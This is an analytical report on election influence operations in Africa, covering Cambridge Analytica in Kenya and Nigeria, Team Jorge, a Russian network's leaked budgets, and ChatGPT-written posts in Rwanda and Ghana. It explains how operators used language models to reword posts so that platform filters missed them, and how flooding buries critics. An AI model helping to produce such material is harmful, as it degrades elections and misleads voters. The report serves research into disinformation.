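In 2017, Kenyans who searched for election news kept seeing advertisements for two anonymous websites. One, The Real Raila, attacked the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, and the other, Uhuru for Us, praised Kenyatta. Privacy International traced both to Harris Media, an advertising agency in Texas, though many Kenyans had suspected Cambridge Analytica. The Real Raila shared an IP address with the agency's website and a visitor-tracking code with several of the agency's known campaigns, and three of the agency's staff had worked on the site. Jubilee denied the findings and said it had organised all its campaigns locally.

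The agency's material played on memories of the violence that killed at least 1,100 people after the 2007 election. One video showed a man running in panic past burning houses in a Kenya governed by Odinga. The agency also claimed that his government would "remove whole tribes".

It is much less clear that this was microtargeting. Showing an advertisement to people who search Google for "Raila Odinga" requires no personal data about them. Harris Media also bought advertisements on social media. Privacy International asked whether it had selected the audience for these by tribe, but could not find out. *Tribal targeting in Kenyan elections*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nevertheless later stated that the agency had targeted voters by ethnicity and region, attributing this to a Reuters summary.

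Cambridge Analytica used radio, which cannot target individuals, as well as social media, according to the Kenyan journalist Larry Madowo in WGBH's *Cambridge Analytica's political work extends far beyond the US* (2018). The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death* recounts that Odinga's coalition had its own American data firm, Aristotle, and that the authorities deported the firm's chief executive the day before the vote. So any advantage Kenyatta gained from data was over an opponent who had also hired a data firm.

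### Hacked material and Team Jorge

In Nigeria, a wealthy businessman hired SCL to help Jonathan defeat his challenger, Muhammadu Buhari. The fee was an estimated £2 million, according to Quartz's *Cambridge Analytica tried to sway Nigeria's last elections with Buhari's hacked emails*. SCL confirmed providing advertising and marketing but denied receiving or using hacked information.

Wylie told MPs that an Israeli intelligence firm, Black Cube, had hacked Buhari's medical records and private emails. He also said that a Canadian contractor, AggregateIQ, had distributed a video of people being dismembered and burned alive, to intimidate voters. AggregateIQ said it had refused to distribute the video. Nix said the client had supplied it and the campaign team had decided not to use it. Wylie gave MPs a copy of one such video, but there is no public evidence of how many Nigerians saw it.

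Black Cube denied any ties to Cambridge Analytica, Harkov reports in *Israeli intelligence firm denies ties to Cambridge Analytica*. Emails that surfaced five years later point to a different Israeli group. In *Team Jorge*, Andrzejewski (2023) describes a May 2015 email in which Nix asked for the surname of "Jorge", from an Israeli "black ops" company. A colleague replied that he was Tal Hanan. The exchange shows that Cambridge Analytica knew Hanan shortly after the Nigerian election. That makes his group a plausible source of the hacked files, but it doesn't prove that he supplied them. Hanan denies any wrongdoing.

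The evidence about Kenya in 2022 is firmer. That summer, undercover reporters posed as agents for an African client and asked Hanan for a demonstration. He opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, digital strategist for the presidential candidate William Ruto, and sent a businessman a message that read "11". Hanan then tried to delete the message but removed it only from Itumbi's side. The businessman still had it when the reporters contacted him, according to *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of journalists who cover organised crime.

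So Hanan could read a campaign's private messages and impersonate its staff a few weeks before the vote. Itumbi's files included an internal poll, which would have been useful to a rival. But Ruto, whose campaign was hacked, won the election, and nobody has established who paid for the break-in or whether anyone used the stolen information. Andrzejewski notes that there is no definitive proof that the group tried to manipulate the election.

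Hanan's group, which reporters call Team Jorge, also sold influence through fake accounts. It claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful, and quoted a usual price of €15 million. Even if true, that 82 percent success rate would not show that the group changed votes, because a consultant who worked mostly for incumbents, in countries where incumbents usually win, could match it without changing any. The group also claimed to control more than 30,000 online profiles. Reporters linked about 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 of its campaigns around the world, or about 80 per campaign, though they probably missed some.

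### What a campaign could know about a voter

African campaigns did not have the American data on which Cambridge Analytica's reputation rests, but a Kenyan party could still learn quite a lot about voters. According to Tactical Tech's *Kenya*, people who registered to vote before the 2017 election gave the electoral commission their national identity number, biometric data and phone number. Candidates could buy the register with some details removed, and the commission also put it on a website where software could copy it in bulk. Parties compiled their own membership lists, with names, birth dates, phone numbers and polling stations, and sometimes enrolled people without asking them. Unlicensed traders sold lists of phone numbers to anyone who wanted to send bulk text messages.

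Kenya and Nigeria also require people to register their SIM cards under their own names, so phone companies and governments can connect a number to a person. I have seen no evidence that SCL obtained such records.

A campaign that knows a voter's name and polling station can often guess their ethnicity. In Kenya, the surname Otieno suggests a Luo family and Kamau a Kikuyu one, and in Nigeria a first name often indicates religion too. Location is informative in Kenya because colonial officials mapped tribes to territories and drew administrative boundaries around them. If nine in ten residents of a rural ward belong to one group, a campaign that assumes everyone does will be right nine times in ten without using names. Names add more information in mixed cities such as Nairobi, but guesses there are also wrong more often, since people intermarry and many use names that don't reveal their ethnicity.

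Knowing someone's ethnicity helps predict their vote, but to persuade people, a campaign needs to know who might change their mind. In the Sierra Leonean debate experiment, voters with an ethnic reason to support the winner barely changed their minds. A database that sorts people by ethnicity mostly identifies supporters to bring to the polls and opponents to discourage from voting, and a party can find both from the last election's results.

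Both countries have since strengthened their data-protection laws. Kenya had no general data-protection law in 2017 but passed one in November 2019. It treats ethnic origin as sensitive and requires organisations to have a lawful reason to process personal data. Nigeria issued a regulation in 2019, and a 2023 Act replaced it as the main law. The Act also protects data on political opinions. Each country now has a regulator that can punish misuse. In 2021, many Kenyans discovered that parties had enrolled them as members without their consent, and complained to Kenya's new data commissioner.

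These laws make it riskier for a company to trade openly in voter lists. They do much less against lists copied before 2019, or against a ruling party with friends in the agencies that hold the data. They also cannot stop a campaign from tailoring its message to a whole ward, which requires no personal data.

### Did any of it work?

Kenyatta won both his elections and Jonathan lost his, but these results don't show whether the consultants affected the vote. Kenyatta might have won without them, and Jonathan might have lost by more. The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa* argues that people have massively exaggerated the firm's impact because they relied on its own claims.

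Reach is easier to assess. In 2017, about 5 million Kenyans were on Facebook and more than 19 million were registered to vote, so advertisements there could have directly reached at most about a quarter of the electorate. Some of the material spread further through WhatsApp and conversation. The writer in The Nation describes an educated friend who, entirely because of things she had seen online, feared that Odinga would massacre her ethnic group. The writer had seen none of this material until she went looking for it. This fits the prediction that targeting would give neighbours different messages from the same side, although people with different friends see different things even without targeting.

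The same article calls the death toll from election-related violence, over 100 people, the most accessible metric of the campaign's impact. That is a poor measure, since Human Rights Watch, which Privacy International cites, counted at least 33 deaths in Nairobi after the August vote and attributed most of them to police action. The drop in turnout from August to the October rerun is also a poor measure, because Odinga's coalition boycotted the rerun.

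The consultants could have measured their effect by leaving out a random tenth of the wards and comparing the results there with those in the other wards. Marx and colleagues measured the effect of text messages in the same 2013 election. Perhaps the firms saw no reason to risk a disappointing answer, or no client asked for a measurement.

Even a tiny effect would have mattered in 2013, when Kenyatta only just avoided a runoff. If SCL's work persuaded one voter in a thousand, or about 12,000 people, to switch to him, that was enough to prevent one. No poll could have detected such a small shift. These campaigns may therefore have mattered even though no effect has been measured, but that is no reason to believe the claims of the people who sold them.

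### How good were the predictions?

The best independent evidence on Cambridge Analytica's methods comes from the ICO, which seized the firm's computers and reconstructed how it processed data. The firm bought voter files and consumer records, matched them to Facebook data by name, birth date and location, and trained models to predict traits such as partisanship and personality. The models gave each person a score, which the firm could use to group similar people and choose advertisements for them.

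Most of the firm's tools came from free, widely used data science software libraries, and the ICO found no proprietary technology or processes. The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration, since the datasets it found were uneven. One had 3,000 data points for each of 100 million people, while a nationwide voter file had about 50 per person.

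Accuracy was a bigger problem. The models had some success with people whose data the firm had used to train them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Models often fail this way because they fit quirks in their training data that don't hold for other people, who make up nearly all of an electorate. Some employees doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the firm's publicity and its work.

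The ICO studied American data and did not test whether any advertisement changed a vote, so its findings don't show whether the firm changed votes in Africa. But if the firm struggled to predict Americans' traits from hundreds of data points on each person, it is unlikely to have done better with only a Kenyan's name, ward and phone number.

### What targeting adds in experiments

Targeting helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a campaign has two advertisements, one about jobs and one about land, and two equally large groups of voters, one concerned with each subject. Each advertisement wins 3 votes per hundred voters in the group that cares about its subject and 1 per hundred in the other. If everyone sees the same advertisement, the campaign wins 2 votes per hundred voters overall. If every voter sees the one on their subject, it wins 3. If the campaign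 puts a fifth of voters in the wrong group, it wins 2.6.

Sending a message to the wrong voters can hurt a campaign much more when the message is ethnic. Suppose an appeal to one ethnic group wins 3 votes per hundred members but loses 5 per hundred outsiders. If a fifth of the people who receive it are outsiders, the campaign gains a net 1.4 votes per hundred, fewer than the 2 it would gain by sending everyone a bland message.

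Most experiments on whether data-driven campaigning changes votes come from the United States, and their results are mixed. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly on advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points. The effects barely differed between types of voter or advertisement, so targeting would add little.

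Targeting did better on policy questions. For *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested a set of advertisements, then used machine learning to choose one for each participant. In their first study, this was on average at least 70 percent more persuasive than alternatives such as showing everyone the single best advertisement. But most of the gain came from one of the two policies tested, and they found no further benefit from targeting people by more than one personal characteristic. The advantage was smaller in a second study, which used targeting to choose the policy each participant saw an advertisement about.

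If one characteristic captures most of the gain from targeting, a campaign has little need for a large database. In Kenya, the obvious characteristic to use is home region, which a campaign can find on a map. But nobody has run this experiment there, and other characteristics may matter more, such as gender, which made some difference in Wantchekon's experiment in Benin.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to what Cambridge Analytica said it could do. It matched Facebook advertisements to personality. In one trial, a beauty retailer's advertisements reached about 3.1 million people. Those that suited the viewer's level of extraversion produced about 50 percent more purchases than those that didn't, but the whole campaign led to only 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people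 reached. At the same rate, advertising to all 5 million Kenyans on Facebook would have produced about 600 purchases, while Kenyatta's official margin in August 2017 was 1.4 million votes.

That comparison illustrates scale and is not a forecast, because voting differs from buying make-up. The 50 percent figure is also uncertain because Facebook's software decided who saw each advertisement, so the people who saw matching advertisements may have differed in other ways from those who saw mismatching ones.

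### Which obstacles AI removes

Much of what Cambridge Analytica's salesmen said in 2018 resembles what vendors now say about AI. Team Jorge was already making this kind of pitch for AI in December 2022, when it showed reporters software that wrote posts on request. Hanan entered a few keywords about Chad's government and asked for ten negative tweets, which appeared twelve seconds later. One complained of the "incompetence and nepotism of president of Chad brother Déby", wording that suggests the software had strung his keywords together. His brother said that with such tools one operator could run 300 profiles and have the whole country repeating a chosen message within two hours. The reporters saw the software write tweets, but they were shown no evidence that a country had repeated its messages.

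A current model would write far better tweets, and it would remove a real obstacle, the time needed to write and translate messages. If a Kenyan party wanted 50 versions of a message in each of ten languages, a team of writers and translators would need weeks to produce the 500 texts. A model could produce them in minutes, provided that it writes those languages well. It can also guess ethnicity from a surname, a task for which a campaign would once have needed a specialist or a patient local volunteer.

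But a campaign with a flawless AI-written appeal to Luo voters will still send it to a Kikuyu voter if its list is wrong. Better writing may even make such a mistake more damaging, if a vivid ethnic appeal offends outsiders more than a dull one. The campaign also has to test different versions on real voters to find out which works, as the American canvassing organisation did in its early trials. Generating more text does not replace that test. Chatbots might avoid part of the data problem by asking voters about themselves, but only if voters agree to talk.

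The other remaining obstacle is delivery, which platforms had partly automated before LLMs arrived. Facebook let advertisers upload a list of supporters and then found other users who resembled them, so a party could target strangers without building its own model. This tool could not reach people who weren't on Facebook.

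## What do covert influence operations in Africa spend, and what do they get for it?

The best-documented covert influence operation in Africa spent about $7.3 million in ten months of 2024, across some 30 countries, 22 of them African. Its staff reported audiences in the millions, but outsiders who checked found much smaller ones, and nobody has shown that the operation changed how people voted. Most of the money went to political work and buying media space, so an AI tool that writes for free would have saved the operators little.

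These figures come from 1,431 pages of internal documents that journalists began publishing in February 2026. Before that, researchers mostly relied on what platforms and fact-checkers happened to catch.

### The record before the leak

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024) documents 189 disinformation campaigns, nearly four times the number reported in 2022, and treats that figure as an undercount. The rise coincides with the arrival of ChatGPT, but a count can't show what caused the increase.

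In May 2019 Facebook took down 265 accounts, pages, groups and events run from Israel, according to *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (2019) by Nathaniel Gleicher, its head of cybersecurity policy. The operators had posed as locals and local news organisations in Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia, and published supposedly leaked information about politicians. They worked for an Israeli firm, the Archimedes Group, which had spent about $800,000 on advertisements and gathered 2.8 million followers, according to CKPG Today's *Facebook busts Israel-based campaign to disrupt elections*. That is about 29 cents per follower, but the figure is a poor guide to the cost of African followers because the most engaged audience was in Malaysia.

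In October 2019 Facebook removed three more networks, which it linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who founded the Wagner mercenary group. They had targeted eight African countries, including Madagascar, Mozambique and Sudan. A platform can see what an operator spends on advertising there, but not what the operator pays newspapers, influencers or politicians.

### People who post for money

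Real people do much of the posting in African campaigns. *Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) describes a fairly standard process. A client writes a brief, and brokers offer it to "mega-influencers", who have built large audiences with posts on sport, entertainment or everyday life. Those who accept use WhatsApp or Telegram groups to give people with ordinary accounts small tasks, such as liking a post or repeating a hashtag at a set time. These people send screenshots as proof and receive mobile money, phone data or a grocery voucher, often worth only a few dollars.

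Kenya had an active market of this kind during its 2022 election. Generating a hashtag there could cost up to $7,000, according to *Elections will reveal SA's exposure to digital influence as a service* by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think-tank. In South Africa, Findlay told Daily Maverick (2025), accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers generally earn R50 to R250 (roughly $3 to $14) for their tasks, while larger accounts can earn a few thousand rand. At the South African rates for small accounts, $7,000 would buy about 500 to 2,600 tasks if the brokers took nothing.

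Clients pay for established accounts that belong to real people because their activity looks like genuine local opinion, though software could press "like" more cheaply. The chain of brokers also lets the client deny involvement.

Cornelissen and colleagues argue that the constant repetition can shape how people vote, but they don't measure this effect. Two of them, Cornelissen and Findlay, founded Murmur Intelligence, a consultancy that analyses social media, so they have some commercial interest in the problem being serious. Despite this, Murmur found little when it examined the Russian campaigns described below.

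### The Company's accounts

The leaked documents concern a Russian network that its staff call the Company and outsiders call Africa Politology. An anonymous source sent the documents to The Continent, a pan-African newspaper, which shared them with journalists in several countries. The journalists judged them authentic after checking them against open sources, interviews and separately obtained financial records, according to The Continent's *The St Petersburg infowar on 22 African countries* (2026).

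Many of the Company's senior people had worked for Prigozhin, who died in August 2023. By the end of that year, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken control and was sending money through two front companies. *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reports that 98 people worked for the network in May 2024, including 34 analysts who monitored 15 countries, wrote briefing notes and ran telephone polls.

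Published figures for the budget differ. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) puts it at almost 660 million roubles over ten months, or $8.6 million. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) gives 7.3 million, once in euros and once in dollars. Exchange rates seem to explain most of the difference. IStories' conversion implies about 77 roubles to the dollar, but in 2024 a dollar cost about 90, and at that rate 660 million roubles is $7.3 million.

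This is not much money for 30 countries. It averages about $24,000 per country per month, although the Central African Republic, Mali, South Africa and Niger got much more than the rest. Cambridge Analytica's reported fee for the 2017 Kenyan election was $6 million.

Layan and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the spending fell under "political science" and the rest under "media placements". The political work included polling, meeting politicians, recruiting informants and drafting laws. Africa Confidential's *How Moscow wages social media war* (2026) describes the whole $7.3 million as spending on influencers and journalists, but this seems inconsistent with the Company's accounts.

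The media money mostly bought articles. In August 2024 the Company placed 516 of them for $340,000, according to an internal statement seen by All Eyes on Wagner, a research group in the consortium. That comes to $659 each. The true average may be lower, since Peruchon and colleagues describe a report on the same month's $340,000 budget that also covers videos and social media posts. Prices varied with the outlet:

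| What the Company bought in 2024 | Reported price | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Article in Savanna News, South Africa | $220 | The Continent |
| Article in Ghana Web | $400 | The Continent |
| Article in Pulse Live, Kenya | $800 | The Continent |
| Article on Libya (the highest price listed) | $10,000 | Peruchon and colleagues |
| Graffiti and a demonstration in Angola | $3,400 | Layan and colleagues |
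| Rally, round table and flash mob in the Central African Republic | $57,000 | IStories |

In February 2024, about fifty motorcyclists rode through Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, to the American embassy, carrying signs supporting Donald Trump. At least 48 articles covered the rally, some from as far away as South Africa, and the Company's records indicate that it paid for much of this coverage. A reader would have seen several apparently independent outlets reporting a real event.

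Some editors may not have known who was paying. Pulse Live's director of content told The Continent that the outlet doesn't always know who ultimately funds articles placed through public relations firms. The director of Alwihda Info, a Chadian outlet with at least 36 articles on the Company's lists, said the outlet had become more vigilant after several dubious requests.

The journalists themselves often received much less than $659. Ephrem Yalike, who worked for the Russians in the Central African Republic and later exposed them, earned about $50 an article, so three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) reports that some Chadian journalists admitted earning the equivalent of €75 to €300 for "sponsored reports".

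The Company also ran fake accounts. In August 2024 one employee ordered Facebook profiles from a supplier, specifying names such as Aminata Djerma and Oumar Koudou. Fake accounts were only one item in a budget that also covered a radio station, conferences and merchandise.

### South Africa: 214 posts or 80,000?

In South Africa's May 2024 general election, the Company wanted to help the ruling African National Congress (ANC), which is friendly to Russia, and damage the Democratic Alliance (DA), which had strongly opposed the war in Ukraine. One month before the vote, it budgeted $118,000 for "special projects", including online campaigns called "DA Racists" and "Burning the DA Flag". Nearly a dozen influencers received an average of $150 for each post against the DA on X, according to *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* (Layan and Peruchon, 2026). Because middlemen were involved,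 it is impossible to tell whether the influencers knew who was paying.

The Company's staff reported reaching 3.6 million people with a campaign that blamed the DA for power cuts, and 1.2 million with a forged hotel bill meant to show that Helen Zille, a senior DA politician, had a young lover. Zille told the journalists she had never heard of the forged bill. According to *Russian propaganda campaign targets South Africa's main opposition party the Democratic Alliance* (Plaut, 2026), staff also wrote that #DAmustfall was for a time the most popular hashtag in the country.

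Murmur Intelligence later examined several of these campaigns for The Continent. One was based on a false story that someone had ordered mugs with a racist slogan for the DA leader's birthday. One of South Africa's biggest paid influencers launched the campaign, but Murmur found only 214 posts linked to it, and none became part of a larger conversation. The other campaigns did about as badly, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *The Legacy of Influence*. #DAmustfall did spread beyond the paid networks, but mainly because DA supporters joined in to dispute it.

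The count of posts shows that hardly anyone passed the story on, though the Company needed people to share it to reach those who didn't follow its influencers. The count doesn't measure how many people read the story, since a single post by an account with a million followers can reach a great many. Murmur also did its analysis after the event, so it may have missed posts that had since disappeared.

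The Institute for Security Studies, which used Murmur's software to study the whole election, found a much larger number. Greg Mills reports in the Daily Friend, a South African opinion site, that the institute found a network of influencer accounts that produced nearly 80,000 posts linked to a set of anti-DA hashtags. At least 375 accounts shared links to dumballiance.com, a fake DA website that the Company had created.

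Both numbers can be right, because 214 refers to one story and 80,000 to a cluster of hashtags used by many accounts. The larger figure shows that the anti-DA effort was much bigger than the mug story suggests. But it measures what influencers produced, many of them for money, and is little evidence of how other people responded.

It is also unclear how much of this the Company paid for. One prominent influencer told the institute that Russian agents had supplied him with ready-made material and paid him up to R50, or $2.70, each time he liked a post, but the institute could not verify this. At $2.70 each, all 80,000 posts would have cost $216,000, nearly twice the budget for special projects. The institute's account, *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks*, adds that its research did not set out to identify foreign campaigns, and that overt foreign influence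 appeared to have been limited.

The ANC's vote fell from 57.5 percent in 2019 to 40.2 percent, while the DA's rose slightly. The ANC then had to form a coalition that included the DA, which the Company had tried to prevent. In *Russia's failed influence campaign casts pall over Mbalula's presidential run*, Grootes calls the operation "staggeringly ineffective" and presumes that it didn't affect the result. The outcome alone can't prove that, but nobody has found evidence that the operation helped the ANC, and any benefit was too small to save its majority.

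Grootes also points out that whoever funded the operation could not be sure where the money went. Agents handled much of it in cash and had good reason to exaggerate their expenses and results. The Company's accounts therefore record what its staff said they spent, which may be more than they actually spent.

### Namibia: a forgery that spread

The Company had more success with a forged letter in Namibia, where it supported the ruling party, SWAPO, in the November 2024 election. The letter, written in the name of a British MP, claimed that Britain was funding the opposition Independent Patriots for Change (IPC) in return for benefits from oil. In July the British ambassador publicly denied that his government had given £750,000 to any party. The denial is independent evidence that the story had spread well beyond the Company's own accounts, and reporting on the denial probably spread it further.

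The Company's staff claimed that 1.7 million people had seen the story on social media. Namibia has about 3 million people and about 1.45 million registered voters. The figure may include repeated views or readers abroad, but it is almost certainly not the number of Namibian voters who saw the letter.

SWAPO's candidate, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, won about 58 percent of the vote, more than 30 points ahead of the IPC's candidate. Peruchon and colleagues write that the letter discredited the opposition. They cite the Company's estimate of the letter's reach and the official denial, neither of which shows that voters changed their minds. Even if the letter had moved 5 percent of all voters from the IPC to SWAPO, she would still have led by more than 20 points without it.

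A month before the vote, Russian agents recorded requests from SWAPO's deputy secretary general for $118,000 to pay 10,000 activists on election day, $23,600 to transport voters and activists, and $17,700 for T-shirts, according to Layan and Peruchon. The documents don't show whether the Company agreed. If the record is accurate, the ruling party could have asked for more propaganda but wanted about $12 per activist and some transport, neither of which an AI model can supply.

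### Madagascar: backing the winner

In the Company's boldest claim, its staff wrote that their intervention in Madagascar's 2018 election had made it "possible to change the results of a presidential election" for the first time in Africa.

They first backed the incumbent, Hery Rajaonarimampianina. After their own research put his popularity at no more than 8 percent, they switched to Andry Rajoelina, a former mayor of the capital. The plan was for 11 other candidates to stay in the race for the first round and then endorse Rajoelina in the second, which he won.

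As with Team Jorge's claimed victories, a win by a candidate who was already likely to win is little evidence that the operation worked. The 11 candidates' endorsements could have mattered more than any advertisement if their supporters voted accordingly. But Layan and Peruchon could not establish whether the Russians organised this bloc or joined an alliance that was already forming. The journalist Gaëlle Borgia, who made a documentary about the election, identified half a dozen candidates whom Russian intermediaries had approached. She said in 2023 that it was difficult to prove Rajoelina had won with Russian help.

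The victory did not bring lasting influence either. Rajoelina at first took positions at the United Nations that suited Moscow, then distanced himself from Russia under American and European pressure. In 2023 the Company planned to spread stories about his corrupt ties to Russia, hoping that Western governments would shun him and he would need Moscow again. The plan didn't work. Soldiers removed him from office in October 2025 after protests over power and water shortages.

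The Company's staff also took credit in their reports about governments, claiming, for example, to have drafted Mali's 2023 mining code. Africa Confidential's *Propaganda swamps social media but Moscow fails to sway the juntas* (2026) credits the code to a Malian mining expert, Mamou Touré, and calls the Company's claims about Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso false or wildly exaggerated. That judgement relies heavily on unnamed analysts, but it matches the pattern in South Africa. Staff wrote these reports for their superiors, so the reports aren't necessarily accurate just because they were secret.

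### How much would AI have saved?

We can use the Company's price list to estimate how many more articles its budget would have bought with AI. If an article costs *c* dollars and AI removes a share *s* of that cost, the new price is *c*(1 − *s*), and the same budget buys 1/(1 − *s*) times as many articles.

The average price of an article in August 2024 was $659. If $50 of that paid for writing, which was Yalike's fee and may not be typical, then writing's share of the price, *s*, is 7.6 percent. Without that expense, the Company could have placed 558 articles on the same budget instead of 516, or 1.08 times as many. If writing made up half of the price, removing that expense would have let the Company place 1,032, or twice as many.

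The top Chadian fee of €300 is about half of $659, so the higher estimate is not absurd. But those journalists were probably paid for their access to outlets as well as their writing, and a model could do the writing but not get the article published. When the Company placed the same text in several outlets, it paid for the writing only once, so writing was an even smaller share of its spending.

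Writing made up an even smaller share of spending for the network as a whole. At $50 each, 516 articles cost about $26,000 to write, out of monthly spending of roughly $730,000. Eliminating that cost would have freed about 4 percent of the budget.

This calculation leaves out the other staff whom AI might replace. Current models can do much of the 34 analysts' work well, such as monitoring the news and writing briefing notes. The published accounts don't give a total for wages, so any estimate of the savings is a guess. If wages took a third of the whole budget and everyone earned the same, replacing all 34 analysts would free about 12 percent of the budget. Together with the savings on writing, that would have let the Company do about 18 percent more. It would still have needed people to meet politicians, hand over cash and organise rallies.

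Fewer staff abroad would also mean fewer arrests. Chad detained two of the Company's operatives in September 2024, and Angola arrested two more in August 2025. An intelligence service might value avoiding arrests more than saving on wages.

AI could also have improved the forgeries. In June 2024 the Company circulated a fake DA letter with Zille's signature. Zille called the letter "so badly written that it is actually an insult". A good LLM would have fixed the English, but it is unclear whether the letter would then have fooled more people, since the DA would have denied it anyway. The mug story failed because hardly anyone outside the paid network picked it up. A more believable story might have changed that, but more posts would not obviously have done so.

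The argument from cost shares is weakest for people who can't afford an operation without AI. For example, a council candidate with $2,500 can't run a campaign if a consultant charges $3,000 to plan and write it. If AI does that work, the candidate can spend the whole $2,500 on distribution, which buys 16 posts at the $150 the Company paid, or several hundred small tasks at South African rates. The relative uplift is infinite because the candidate started from zero, but 16 posts is still few, and the Company got little from a campaign with 214. They might still matter in a small race between little-known candidates.

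The largest possible saving would come from replacing the paid crowd. If AI-run accounts could pass for established local users, an operator would no longer need to pay people $3 to $14 per task, and *s* could rise towards 90 percent, at which point the same money would buy ten times as much activity. The accounts would need histories and followers that people trusted, and they would have to survive platform moderation. Some operators were already using ChatGPT by 2024, but the market that Cornelissen and colleagues described in March 2026 still relied more on paid, real people than on automated accounts.

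## What changed when influence operators began using language models?

Language models let influence operators write more posts, vary the wording and work in more languages with fewer people, but they don't seem to have brought operators a larger audience. In the documented cases, messages spread furthest when popular accounts posted them or news outlets published them, while networks that posted in bulk got almost no response. However, these are only the operations that somebody caught, and the African networks of 2024 used much weaker models than today's.

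OpenAI has published most of these cases because it can see what operators type into ChatGPT. This gives it details that an outside researcher could rarely find, such as feedback from an operator's manager. But OpenAI sees only its own users, and because it sells language models, it has some interest in concluding that they made little difference.

### How OpenAI rates spread

OpenAI compares operations on the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company. It has six categories:

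1. Posts stay within one community on one platform.
2. Posts appear on several platforms without spreading to new communities, or spread to new communities on one platform.
3. Posts spread to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry the story.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats the story or responds to it.
6. The story leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence.

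The scale ranks a message by the kind of place it reached, not by how many people saw or believed it. A little-read article on a small news site can outrank a post with 150,000 views. An operation that plants articles therefore gets a high rating almost by definition.

### Rwanda's 650,000 messages

A month before Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, stood for re-election, *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) exposed a network of X accounts that promoted him. In *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024), Wack counts at least 464 accounts and more than 650,000 messages since January 2024. The operators wrote the messages with ChatGPT and other tools.

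That volume comes to about 3,800 messages a day. If a person can write a short post every minute, eight people working full time could have written that many by hand, and fewer people would have been enough if some of the messages were reposts.

The bigger benefit was probably that coordinated posts became harder to detect. Earlier networks posted the same text from many accounts, and X regularly removed those posts using software that flags identical wording, according to Africa Confidential. The Rwandan operators used ChatGPT to express the same message in many different words. But they sometimes carelessly posted their prompts along with the output, which helped the researchers trace the accounts.

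OpenAI followed up on Clemson's findings and banned ChatGPT accounts linked to individuals in Rwanda, then banned new accounts that were generating similar material. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes comments mostly in English, with many in French and Kinyarwanda. It also points out that there are only so many ways to say in one sentence that the ruling party has been good for Rwanda, so thousands of versions begin to resemble one another.

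None of the posts that OpenAI identified on X got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and many got none. Other posts could have done better, because OpenAI describes the volume it saw only as "at least in the thousands", which may be a small part of the 650,000. The network's hashtags, such as #ToraKagame24 ("vote Kagame 24"), sometimes reached the top ten trends in Rwanda, which could have exposed people who didn't follow its accounts to its posts. But other people used the hashtags too, and operators were already pushing hashtags up the rankings in 2017, without LLMs.

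### Drowning out critics

Kagame had won more than 98 percent of the vote in 2017, and Wack calls the 2024 result a foregone conclusion, partly because opposition candidates had been expelled. The network focused most often on the conflict in eastern Congo, not the election. It also responded to Rwanda Classified, an investigation by a group of journalists into the suspicious death of the Rwandan reporter John Williams Ntwali. The accounts filled discussions of the investigation with praise for the government, posts about Rwanda's ties to sports clubs, and attacks on the journalists.

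Operators use this tactic, called flooding, to make critics hard to find rather than to persuade anyone. If people post 100 messages an hour about an investigation and a network adds 300 of its own, someone who reads the latest 20 will see, on average, five genuine messages instead of 20. This works even if nobody likes the network's posts. Flooding is less effective on platforms that show popular posts first, because posts without likes sink to the bottom.

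Rewording probably helps more with flooding than with persuasion, since a platform can delete identical posts much more easily than varied ones. But nobody has measured how many readers missed the investigation because of the network. People also flood discussions without LLMs. When Kenyans protested against a finance bill in 2024, a suspicious network of accounts boosted hashtags that promoted the bill and attacked the protesters, according to DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024). Hired influencers in Kenya had been flooding social media with hashtags since at least 2022.

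Wack suggests the posts had another purpose, to serve as evidence of Kagame's popularity and the election's legitimacy. That too could work without many readers. Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified* reports that after the network was exposed, one of its accounts called for the resignation of South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, using images made by Grok, the AI built into X.

### Ghana: one operation or two?

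Before Ghana's election in December 2024, Dimitriadis reported in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* that 171 fake accounts were using ChatGPT to spam X with support for the ruling New Patriotic Party. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the report.

OpenAI also banned a group of ChatGPT accounts before the election. Its *Covert influence operation* (2025) links them to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. The people using the accounts supported the ruling party's candidate, Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia, through a supposed youth initiative called Empowering Ghana. The initiative had accounts on six platforms and a website with a street address in Australia.

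The operators faked much of their audience. They would have ChatGPT write 30 short comments praising a policy, then post all 30 from a single account under one of their own posts. Many of the initiative's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, so real people probably wrote at most two of them. The Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but more than half also followed the same account about Australian legislation, which suggests many were not real Ghanaians.

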